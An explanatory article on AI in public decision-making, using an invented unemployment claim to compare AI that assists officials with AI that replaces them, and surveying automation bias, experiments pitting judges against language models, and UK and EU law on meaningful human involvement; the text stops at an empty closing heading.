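# Augmentation versus replacement of human judgement in AI-assisted public decisions

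## What is the difference between AI that assists an official and AI that replaces one?

In AI-assisted public decision-making, a public authority uses software to help decide a person's case, such as whether she receives a benefit, a residence permit, a council flat or a fine. The official is the person who exercises the authority's power in that case, such as a caseworker, an adjudicator or a judge. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* that American government agencies decide more such cases each year than all the federal courts combined. The agencies' decisions are often late and often wrong. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) report in *The Spectrum of AI Integration* that nearly half of all refusals of food assistance in the United States in 2022 rested on a mistaken human decision or lacked proper notice.

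Authorities that buy AI usually promise that a human being will still decide. Nevada, for example, planned to use a Google system in unemployment benefit appeals. Fortune (2024) reported that the software would summarise hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend approval or denial, and that a person would make the final decision. This promise can describe two different arrangements. In augmentation, AI informs an official whose assessment still changes the outcome when it should. In replacement, AI determines the outcome, either because no official takes part or because the official's involvement makes no difference to it.

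### One claim, stage by stage

In an invented example, Dana Reyes worked nights in a warehouse, quit in March and applied for unemployment benefit. She mentioned in passing on the form that the shift was always understaffed and had stopped feeling safe. The agency notified her employer, who replied that she had walked out without giving a reason.

According to Martin and colleagues, American adjudicators deciding a claim like this mainly ask whether the claimant earned enough to qualify and whether she left the job through no fault of her own. An adjudicator can answer the first question in a minute from Dana's pay records. The second takes more work and has five stages.

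The official first gathers facts. She writes to Dana and to the employer, asking what the hazard was, whether Dana reported it and what the manager did. This can take weeks. Then she summarises the replies, which may run to forty pages and partly contradict each other. She assesses the facts against the rules to determine whether the law accepts short staffing in this warehouse as a reason for quitting. She then chooses whether to grant or refuse the benefit. Finally, the agency acts on her choice by sending a letter and perhaps a payment.

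*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts the work a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. The work in each class can range from fully manual to fully automatic. Dana's five stages fit the four classes if summarising and assessing both count as analysis.

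| Stage of Dana's claim | Class of function | AI assists | AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Information acquisition | Drafts questions for the official to edit | Sends follow-up questions itself |
| Summarising | Information analysis | Finds relevant passages in the file | Writes the only account that the official reads |
| Assessing | Information analysis | Checks the official's draft for errors | Determines whether Dana's reason meets the rule |
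| Choosing an outcome | Decision and action selection | Recommends a grant or a refusal | Grants or refuses with nobody reviewing |
| Acting | Action implementation | Prepares the letter | Sends the letter and the money |

Since each row has its own setting, a single case can be assisted at one stage and automated at another. A language model might draft the questions to Dana, the official might read the answers and decide alone, and a payment system might release the money without human oversight. Asking whether "the decision" is automated therefore makes little sense without specifying the stage.

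A prototype from Colorado fits almost entirely in the top row. Magesh and colleagues observed that adjudicators there kept private banks of questions, often in Excel, which they copied, pasted and edited. The researchers' prototype uses one language model to suggest topics to follow up and another to draft questions on the topics the adjudicator picks. The adjudicator can reword the questions, delete them or add her own. Even this modest help changes the job, because an adjudicator who used to think up questions now judges a list. Parasuraman and colleagues described this kind of shift when they wrote that automation changes human activity and does not merely supplant it.

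Other scholars rank uses of AI on a single scale. *Automated decision-making and good administration* (Roehl, 2023) ranks systems from those that collect and present data, through those that also suggest a decision, to those that decide with no public servant involved. Martin and colleagues rank nine uses in unemployment insurance by their probable influence on the outcome. Routine process automation and text recognition rank low, document summaries, error checks and chatbots fall in the middle, and preliminary decisions and full automatic adjudication rank high. They use this ranking to argue that safeguards should grow with influence, because a rule that treats text recognition like automatic adjudication will block harmless improvements.

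The argument is sensible, but the chart ranks types of tool by their probable effect. Summaries are near the harmless end, yet a summary that leaves out Dana's remark about safety all but determines the outcome of her claim if the official reads nothing else.

A fraud flag is meant to tell an official where to look, but it becomes the decision if nobody reviews it, as happened in Michigan. In 2013 the state introduced MiDAS, a system that automated the review of unemployment cases, including the search for fraud. Within two years the agency had charged more than 40,000 people with misrepresentation and demanded roughly five times what it had paid them in benefits, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Magesh and colleagues put the number of false accusations at more than 20,000, with fines as high as $100,000 for some people.

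### What the official's judgement changes

To tell who decided, we therefore need to know whether the outcome would have been different if the official had judged the case differently, and whether her judgement makes a difference in the right cases. Her name at the bottom of the letter is weak evidence of either.

Suppose software recommends an outcome in 100 claims and gets 90 of them right. Three officials, Ames, Brandt and Cole, each handle the same 100 claims. Ames confirms every recommendation, so 90 claims are decided correctly and 10 wrongly. Brandt reads the files, confirms the 90 sound recommendations and corrects the other 10, so all 100 are decided correctly. Cole distrusts the software and reverses ten sound recommendations, which leaves 80 correct decisions. AI has augmented Brandt and replaced Ames, although both sign 100 letters. Cole does change outcomes, but every change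 is a mistake, so the claimants would have done better with Ames.

Brandt and Cole override the software each time they depart from its recommendation. Ames shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Cole shows under-reliance, the tendency to reject or ignore machine advice that is correct. These differences don't show in the 80 claims where the software was right and all three officials agreed with it. A high rate of agreement can come from a careful official with a good tool or from an official who has stopped reading.

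In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EDPS, the European Union's data protection supervisor, treats this as a classic case of automation bias. But frequent agreement alone doesn't establish bias, because the officers may have agreed with the tool on the merits. The paper's general point is more convincing. If a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation".

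Discretion is the room the law leaves an official to choose between outcomes or weigh circumstances. The official has no discretion over whether Dana earned enough, because she either reached the threshold or did not. If the statute accepts "unsafe conditions" as a reason to quit but doesn't say how unsafe they must be, the official has some discretion. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) traces the modern study of discretion to the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who argued in 1980 that front-line staff cannot carry out policy without it, since the rules they work under are often ambiguous or contradict one another.

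### From the counter to the system

Officials began to lose their discretion long before anyone offered them AI. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in the Dutch student grant system. In the early decades, officials at the State Student Grants Department decided each application on the student's whole situation. They knew most of their students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. But their discretion also allowed unfair decisions. They gave girls less than boys because they reasoned that a girl could sew her own clothes, and one head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. The department was what Lipsky calls a street-level bureaucracy, an office whose staff meet citizens and have real discretion over what those citizens receive.

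Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Each step that moved to the computer forced the office to standardise the step before it. Letters with fixed wording required fixed categories of outcome, which in turn required fixed questions. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. They remained formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they pressed a button. The computer had replaced their judgement without using machine learning.

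In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment rules in detail. Staff now typed in forms, the computer decided and printed the letter, and a person considered the case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. About ten years later applicants began entering their own data, and the typists' jobs began to disappear too. The result is a system-level bureaucracy, where computers handle routine cases from start to finish and staff build the systems, answer questions and deal with objections. Dutch speeding fines changed in the same way. From 1990 a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency's computers issued the fine, with no human involvement unless the driver appealed.

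Discretion passed to the software designers, who now had to decide what a vague word in the statute meant. The Dutch designers, for instance, built their own reading of the rules on students' travel expenses into the system, and an administrative court rejected that reading. A designer's odd reading of a rule affects every case the system handles, not just one caseworker's. In an update, *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) call the people who build these systems the new street-level bureaucrats, although they never see an individual case. Computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens filed each year.

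Some dispute that front-line officials lost their discretion. Zouridis and colleagues themselves report Dutch research that found officials still exercising it out of sight, and note that staff who enter information into a system can influence its output. Goldsmith and Yang find support in the literature for the view that technology curtails discretion and for the view that it enables discretion, depending on the task. They argue that AI redistributes discretion between levels of an institution. Their paper is mainly conceptual, but the Dutch history fits its argument well.

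Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large offices that process thousands of cases under a legal framework. They expected automation to go furthest where the law consists of if/then rules, because a programmer can turn "if income is below X, pay Y" into code. A statute that only lists interests for the official to weigh gives the programmer much less to code.

### What language models added

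Language models weaken that limit. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides government systems into five types. Hand-coded systems apply rules that people wrote, as many American benefits platforms do. Glass-box systems learn rules from data, and people can inspect those rules; one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Black-box systems also learn from data, but even experts cannot read the resulting rules. General-purpose systems, which include large language models, start from broad training and adapt to many tasks. Agentic systems also take a series of actions by themselves.

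A hand-coded system could calculate Dana's earnings, and a scoring model could rate her claim for fraud risk. A language model can work on the open-ended part of the file, which earlier automation mostly left to people. It can read her account of the night shift, compare it with the employer's reply and draft two pages on whether she had good reason to leave, which neither of the older systems could do. Agentic systems could in principle run all five stages of her claim in one go.

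A language model's fluency may improve an official's judgement or weaken it. She can question the model, ask it for the opposite argument and refine what it gives her, and Goldsmith and Yang think this may make her judgement more reflective. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that the model's explanations need not reflect the actual basis of its output, and that their persuasiveness may increase automation bias. An official given only a score of 17 out of 20 has to work out the reasons herself, whereas a draft decision comes with reasons already written in the right tone, ready to sign. Fluent answers can also misstate the law. New York City's chatbot for business owners, for example, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

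Offices are now using such tools on individual cases. Route Fifty reports that Michigan has a "case reader" for food-assistance applications that runs on Google's Vertex AI. Nevada was rolling out its unemployment appeals tool in March 2026, after disappointing accuracy had delayed it, according to an Associated Press story in the Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). A hostile opinion piece in The Nevada Independent describes a tool that reviews the hearing transcript, applies state law and drafts the decision, which a state employee "looks over" before it becomes final.

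### Same tool, same procedure

Two invented appeal offices illustrate how much depends on the official's review. Both use the same drafting tool and the same one-page procedure, in which the AI writes a draft and the official reviews it and then decides. Dana has lost her first claim and appeals. The draft recommends refusal because it gives no weight to a remark about safety on page 31 of the transcript.

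In the northern office, an official has an hour for each file and can change a draft without asking anyone. She reads page 31 and allows the appeal. In the southern office, an official has eight minutes, a supervisor who wants written reasons for every override, and a colleague who got into trouble last year for reversing a draft that turned out to be right. This official sends the draft out unchanged. The EDPS describes fear of getting into trouble this way as a reason why people with formal authority to override a system do not use it.

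Rystrøm and colleagues, citing earlier work on public organisations, point out that identical algorithms can produce different outcomes in different settings. The law has tests for whether an official's involvement is meaningful, and auditors have ways to measure it, but both need facts that the written procedure leaves out. Public registers of government AI tend to omit these facts too. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems in Canada's federal register, 86% of them for internal use, and found that the entries systematically obscure the discretion and training of the people who work with the systems, so Dana's two offices would have the same entry in a register of that kind.

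## Why require a human official at all?

The official in the southern appeal office adds nothing to the drafts she signs, so the office could save her salary by letting the software send the letters. Whether claimants would lose anything depends on what an official is for, and people who want to keep her give four answers. She can catch the software's mistakes. She can attend to circumstances that the rule-makers never foresaw. Her superiors, the courts and the public can hold her accountable. Finally, her defenders argue that the state owes a claimant a decision, with reasons, from someone who can understand the claimant.

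If an official is there only to catch mistakes, the case for requiring her ends once the software makes fewer mistakes without her. The other reasons for requiring an official may still hold, but they all depend on her doing more than signing the decision.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose software recommends whether to grant each of 1,000 claims and gets 900 right. An official who catches half of the 100 errors corrects 50 decisions, but she does harm each time she reverses a correct recommendation. If she reverses more than 50 of the 900 correct recommendations (about 5.6%), claimants as a group would do better without her. If the software improves to 990 right and she still catches half the errors, she corrects only five decisions, and wrongly reversing five of the 990 correct recommendations (about 0.5%) would cancel that benefit.

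Let p be the share of the AI's recommendations that are right, d the share of wrong ones the official corrects, and f the share of right ones she wrongly rejects. She raises accuracy only if (1 − p) × d is greater than p × f. As p rises, f must be lower for her to raise accuracy, and only trials of officials working with AI can show whether it is low enough in practice. The formula also gives equal weight to wrongful refusals and wrongful payments, though a claimant who is wrongly refused may lose their flat.

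Machines already seem to do better than people by this measure in some decisions. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) discusses a 2018 study of bail in New York, where judges were legally required to consider only whether a defendant would flee. A statistical model predicted flight much better than the judges did. The researchers estimated that using it in place of judges could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime.

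### Huq's case for the machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) asks whether anything justifies a general right to have a human decide. He limits the question to decisions that the state makes in large numbers and has enough past data to predict well. These include welfare claims and the predictions behind bail and sentencing, but exclude much of what courts now settle at trial. Within those limits, he examines accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the demand for reasoned and individual treatment, and harm to society at large as possible justifications. He finds that none of them supports a general right.

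Huq holds people to the standard that critics apply to machines. He doubts that human minds are any easier to see into than the algorithms critics call opaque. Police officers who stop people in the street and courts that decline to hear a case often give no reasons, which is another complaint made about algorithms. He thinks the comparison may even favour the machine on dignity. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the law professor Cary Coglianese quotes Huq's description of appearing before an official who hurriedly sizes a person up, learns their failings and perhaps dislikes them, all of which an impersonal process avoids. Coglianese adds that people who now wait years for a ruling might well prefer an automated one, and expects that some will eventually claim a right to it.

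Huq says the remedy for a flawed tool is a better tool. He therefore proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which must also respect due process, privacy and equality. He points to Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave in to community pressure and dropped a very effective tool for finding defective water pipes. The city found far fewer once people made the choices instead.

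Much of this is right. The many faulty refusals in American food assistance weaken the case for human officials. But Huq compares the machine we could build with the overworked office we have, and a government could spend the money on the office instead. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to all arguments of this kind. They say that these arguments simplify both human and machine decision-making, and that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

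*Hardwiring Hercules* (Cox, 2026) describes how defenders of machines answer each objection by saying that it only shows the need for a better decision, whoever makes it. The strongest reply is that we can't always tell which decision is better. With bail in New York we can, because a released defendant either turns up in court or doesn't, but nothing that happens later will show whether Dana had good reason to leave the warehouse. Huq accepts that machines may do worse on fundamental value choices, and even a routine claim involves a small value choice when the statute uses a word like "good".

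### Are judges worse than GPT-4o?

Two experiments on judges show how hard it is to say which decision is better. In 2016 the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the judges had to decide whether the prosecution needed to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes. The researchers varied the precedent, which was legally relevant, and the defendant's character, which was not. Some judges received a precedent that supported upholding the conviction, and others received one that supported overturning it. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal.

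Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, 25 times in each of the four combinations of defendant and precedent. GPT-4o followed the precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. The judges favoured the sympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no statistically significant effect on them. The gap was widest when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction, where GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time and the judges did so about 40% of the time. No judge mentioned sympathy in the written reasons.

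Posner and Saran don't think GPT-4o is the better judge, mainly because 91 law students who had taken the same test decided much as the model did. If strictness makes the model a better judge than the professionals, it makes the students better judges too, which Posner and Saran find absurd. This argument seems too quick, because students could be better than judges at putting sympathy aside and worse at the rest of the job. Their other argument is stronger. Legal formalists hold that a judge should apply the legal materials and nothing else, whereas legal realists hold that judges do, and sometimes should, depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. The experiment can't settle which of them is right, so it can't show who judged well.

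Caution is also warranted because the judges were few, had an hour and saw one unusual case. GPT-4o read summaries of the longest documents, and those summaries may have left out the hints about character. When Posner and Saran gave newer models the full file, sympathy affected the results in about half of the tests, once in the wrong direction.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), uses a more ordinary case. A woman is badly injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and similar losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The legal scholars Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 federal judges which state's law applied. Some judges were asked to imagine sitting in Wyoming, where a rule requires courts to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The others were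 asked to imagine sitting in South Dakota, where a standard tells courts to work out which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and use that state's law. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both people lived.

By this answer key, GPT-5 was right in all 200 runs and the judges were right in 52% of cases. The judges tended to err against the cap, applying it in 31% of cases when 46% was correct under the key. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's looser standard. Posner and Saran suspect that many judges were unwilling to leave a disfigured woman with a third of her damages, and that the looser standard let them avoid doing so.

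They also doubt the answer key. South Dakota's test lets a court weigh where the injury happened as well as where the parties lived, so some of the "errors" may be proper uses of discretion. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part. But this defence doesn't apply to Wyoming. Where the Wyoming rule required the cap and the injured woman was the more sympathetic party, only about a third of a small group of judges applied the cap.

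The newest models in the study were the strictest. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, while the older GPT-4o scored 90% and showed a weaker form of the judges' bias against the cap. Posner and Saran can imagine AI deciding low-stakes disputes in which the rules apply mechanically, subject to review by human judges. They want judges to keep the final say because the public can stop agreeing on a rule.

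### The case nobody foresaw

Suppose the guidance on unsafe work covers chemicals and broken machinery but not short staffing. A strict reader would refuse Dana. An official who finds that absurd might read "unsafe" more generously, or tell her superiors that the guidance has a gap. This used to be an easy argument for requiring a human official, but a language model can now also identify the gap and draft a case in Dana's favour.

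Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, offer a version of the argument for human officials that would hold even if the software improved. Drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, they point out that officials differ in moral outlook. In an office, a strict colleague offsets a lenient one, and sooner or later somebody questions a bad instruction or blows the whistle. A government that buys one model for all its offices loses this variety, and may then treat an unforeseen case in the same wrong way everywhere. Running the model many times does not restore the variety. Posner and Saran note that the differences between their own 100 runs were random, while the differences between judges reflected, among other things, their different life experiences.

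Differences among officials also harm some people. The Dutch grant officials who gave girls less because girls could sew were acting on a personal moral outlook too. So the argument supports having differing officials with discretion and some way of correcting the bad ones, but it does not obviously require a person to handle every file. An office could automate plain cases and send unusual ones to people, provided that a person or system can reliably tell them apart.

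### Who answers for it?

Schmitz and Bryson's main argument is about responsibility. A democracy can trust a bureaucracy with power because voters, courts and superiors can reward and punish its officials, who care about their jobs, rank and liberty. Engineers can make software respond to incentives, but they can just as easily switch the response off or wipe the memory of it, and deleting a program does not punish it. If an agency nevertheless treats a system as the responsible party, it creates what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink, a gap in responsibility that goes unnoticed because people believe the machine is responsible.

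They argue that agencies create such gaps by design and can avoid them. Their moral agency framework has three rules:

- Keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects.
- Make sure that people can verify the system's outputs.
- Introduce AI only where it harms neither the faithful execution of the law nor the long-term stability that a civil service provides.

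An official can sometimes verify a system's output without understanding how the model works. For example, if a system marks the points on which two documents disagree, the official can read both and check whether it marked them correctly.

Under the framework, an accountable person must have something to lose and real room to decide. The southern official has something to lose but no real room to decide. Schmitz and Bryson borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in her position, who takes the blame for a system she could not control. On this reasoning, an office that keeps her on to sign letters may be less accountable than one that automates openly and makes its director answer for the software. The framework requires accountable people, but not one for each file. Michigan's fraud system shows a possible drawback, because a director who answers for 40,000 charges does so only after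 the letters have gone out.

Others tie answerability more closely to the person who decides. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue, according to a review on the law site Jotwell, that whoever judges should be open to judgment in turn. They call this role-reversibility and think it makes a decision-maker take the matter seriously. An unemployment adjudicator, unlike software, could lose her own job and have her own claim judged. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further goals, which a state with AI judges might achieve in other ways. If the goal is seriousness, heavy penalties for people who carelessly build and buy these systems might partly achieve it.

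### Reasons and long files

Nevada hoped its tool would cut the time for an unemployment appeal ruling from three hours to five minutes, according to a report quoted in AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). If a referee disagrees with the tool's draft and revises it, the agency investigates the discrepancy. A referee can't read a long hearing transcript in five minutes, so the claimant may receive reasons that no one at the agency has weighed.

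Huq could answer that human reasons are no more honest, and the judges who kept quiet about sympathy support that point. But an official can adopt reasons as her own, and then she has to defend them when Dana asks about page 31, or give them up and change the outcome. To do that, she needs authority over the result and has to understand the file, and the southern office gives her eight minutes to study it.

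AI might also help Ames understand more. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that modern government has become too complex for the people who are supposed to check it. A recent American revision that changed one number, the limit on fine-particle air pollution, took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble. During the Supreme Court's deliberations in a 1984 pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Ames may have deferred to the software for the same reason, since she confirmed every recommendation it made.

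Caputo argues that government has lost scrutability, meaning how easily outsiders can understand what an agency did and who was responsible. AI could restore it by putting technical material into plain terms, identifying the assumptions behind a conclusion and letting a judge question a record too large to read. The article focuses more on courts, Congress and the public than on caseworkers. For mass decisions such as benefits, Caputo suggests sampling cases to estimate rates of error and bias, and using AI to write each refused applicant a personal explanation. Agencies would keep a dossier on every AI system they use, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. Caputo presents all this as a possibility and doesn't promise that politics will allow it.

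The same idea would suit a referee with a 400-page file. She could ask AI where the file discusses safety and be on page 31 within a minute. But she would then rely on AI for the knowledge she needs to check AI. She can easily check a page reference, but if the answer is that safety never comes up, she has to trust it or read the whole file.

### The person on the other side

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, a paper chiefly about large life choices, objects that research on human oversight focuses on whether the judge or caseworker still exercises sound judgement. For Ji, it matters at least as much whether the person subject to the decision has room to understand, question and reshape it. According to the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Legibility, answerability, and refusal*, such a person needs to be able to reach a human with the authority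 to change the outcome, and her challenge must make a difference. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, likewise base the right to an explanation of courtroom AI on the ability to contest it. By that test, Dana needs to know that her remark about safety was given no weight, and has little use for an account of how the model works.

This also exposes a gap in the case for replacement. Huq himself describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq's remedy is a better check, but a check that is right 99% of the time is still wrong about ten people in every thousand, and each of them needs a way to show the mistake. Huq's proposal leaves room for this, since a claimant could challenge a badly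 calibrated decision in court. Huq also suggests that the dispute over human decisions is really about when, rather than whether, people take part.

Many governments have chosen to involve a human after the automated decision. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed human review of important automated decisions, with final authority for the reviewer. This review helps only the people who ask for it, and a claimant whose letter has no mention of page 31 may not see anything to challenge.

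## When does the law count an official's involvement as meaningful?

A right to have a human review an automated decision helps Dana only if the agency or a court accepts that the decision was automated. The southern appeal office would deny that it was, because an official signed the letter.

Data protection law in the United Kingdom and the European Union treats a decision taken without meaningful human involvement as solely automated, which gives the person concerned rights that she would not have against an official's decision. US federal agencies instead have to judge how much weight the software's output carries in the decision, regardless of who signs it.

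### Articles 22A to 22D

After leaving the EU, Britain kept the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as its own law, the UK GDPR. Article 22 of both versions prohibited solely automated decisions with serious effects on a person, subject to exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Most of the Act's data protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of* (2026).

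Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". It is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant effect on them. The restrictions and safeguards in the articles that follow apply only to decisions that are both solely automated and significant.

Article 22B restricts such decisions when they rest on special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity and religion. Article 22C requires safeguards. The authority must tell the person about the decision, let her respond, and give her a way to contest it and have a human intervene. Article 22D lets ministers use regulations, rather than a new Act, to change which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

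The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, described the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy). As far as these Articles go, a British authority can now automate most decisions about people if it provides the safeguards. It needs a meaningfully involved official only if it wants to avoid providing those safeguards, or if it uses special category data and cannot meet the stricter conditions.

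This gives an organisation a reason to overrate its own staff's involvement. The clearest evidence comes from private employers. According to the law firm Reed Smith, an ICO report on recruitment found that many organisations treated their hiring as outside the rules because they claimed human review, though the review was often superficial or inconsistent. Arnold & Porter add that several employers did not know or did not acknowledge that their decisions were solely automated. A draft ICO impact assessment (2026) also refers to evidence of inconsistent practice on meaningful human involvement.

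### What the regulator expects of the official

The Act does not define "meaningful". The ICO set out its reading in draft guidance on 31 March 2026. In the chapter that deals with the threshold, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator lists five things that the human should do or have:

- She assesses the decision at a point where her review can affect the outcome.
- She is able to influence the outcome.
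- She has the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
- She has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- She takes into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

The second and third items sound alike, but an official can meet one without the other. A clerk who may attach a comment for her manager has some influence but no authority. The official in the southern office has the authority to change any draft but little influence in practice. The ICO wants "real human control over the end result", so her job description alone shouldn't satisfy it. The ICO's draft guidance offers little help with an official who is allowed to change an outcome but has good reason to fear doing so.

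The training requirement may be the hardest to meet. A strict reading would make meaningful involvement impossible with any black-box model, which is probably not the intention. Under a looser reading, the official would need to know what the model takes in, where it tends to fail and what its score does not measure. The ICO still treats complexity as a reason for suspicion. An authority must consider how far a decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour, because reviewers find a profile difficult to explain or challenge.

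The fifth item concerns page 31 of Dana's transcript. An official who has the power to allow the appeal but reads only the draft has not taken the relevant facts into account.

The official should apply the criteria every time she decides about a person, so the ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks as a substitute. If she examines only one decision in twenty, the other nineteen are made without human involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of how the official took part.

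The involvement must also come before the authority applies the decision to the person, while a human can still change it. The ICO gives the example of a bank that automatically sets credit limits from customers' profiles and has staff look at a case only if the customer complains. The first decision lacks meaningful involvement, however well staff handle the complaint. Likewise, if an unemployment agency automated Dana's first refusal, human review on appeal would not count as meaningful involvement in that refusal.

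The ICO also takes the view that a person who only enters data for the system to process has not taken part in the decision. Neither has a person who only designed or built the system, because that work comes long before any particular case. The Dutch student grant offices of the late 1980s would therefore fail the ICO's test, since their typists entered data and their designers had discretion over the rules but took no part in individual cases.

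The ICO illustrates meaningful involvement with a workplace example. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. This is an easy case, because the manager can check a list of dates in seconds and probably knows the employee. An official given a risk score built from forty variables is in a much worse position to check it, and the chapter has no worked example in which such an official's involvement counts as meaningful.

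Parliament's test also measures only whether a person took part in the decision, not whether they improved it. Cole, whose every override was a mistake, could satisfy all five criteria if he had proper training and read the files. An authority can therefore pass the test without showing that claimants are better off.

### Is applying a rule a decision?

An authority can also fall outside the Articles because its system did not make a "decision". In the ICO's view, a decision involves some evaluation or analysis of personal information, and a system that only applies a rule a human has already set may not be making one. The ICO's example is a till that rejects a payment card because the shop has chosen not to accept that type.

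The example is harmless, but public administration is full of rules that humans set in advance. A speed camera and a computer that issue a fixed fine apply such a rule, as does a program that compares Dana's earnings with a threshold. On one reading of the draft, neither system makes a decision of its own, so the people affected don't get the safeguards. But the ICO lists fines, tax liabilities and refusals of benefits among the outcomes with legal effect, which would be odd if the ordinary way of automating them fell outside the rules. Guidelines that European regulators finished in 2018 also treat speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as automated decision-making. It would help if the final British guidance settled the point, since benefits offices still rely heavily on hand-coded rules.

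### Still a draft

The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026. Arnold & Porter reported in August that the final guidance was due that summer and that a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions would probably not take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance.

The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the new body's 13 November report on online advertising, still lists the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming", so the March text seems to have still been a draft in mid-November. An authority can use the draft as the best available evidence of the regulator's view, but the details could change,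 and a court could read Article 22A differently.

### Article 22 in the European Union

The EU has kept the older structure. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. Public authorities mostly rely on legal authorisation. An EU authority that misjudges an official's involvement may therefore have broken a prohibition, whereas a British authority making the same mistake may only have left out safeguards.

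Under the same 2018 guidelines from European regulators, a decision can still count as "solely" automated when a human contributes to it. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role, and someone who routinely applies automated results without any actual influence on them doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Much of the British list comes from these guidelines.

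Courts can still disagree about the same reviewers. In the best-documented dispute, which involved a private company, Uber told the Dutch courts that a team of employees had decided to block several drivers for suspected fraud. The district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021. The court of appeal rejected it in 2023 because Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. A public authority would have the same difficulty if its only record of an official's involvement was a signature.

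The Dutch regulator has since gone further, fining Uber €824,990,000 partly for failing to inform drivers properly and partly for automatically deactivating their accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The conduct dated from 2018 to 2022, and 171 French drivers had complained. Even drivers whose accounts were deactivated temporarily lost their Uber income during that time. The regulator's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first, which matches the ICO's position on timing (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber has appealed, so the fine doesn't yet settle the law.

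### When a score is the decision

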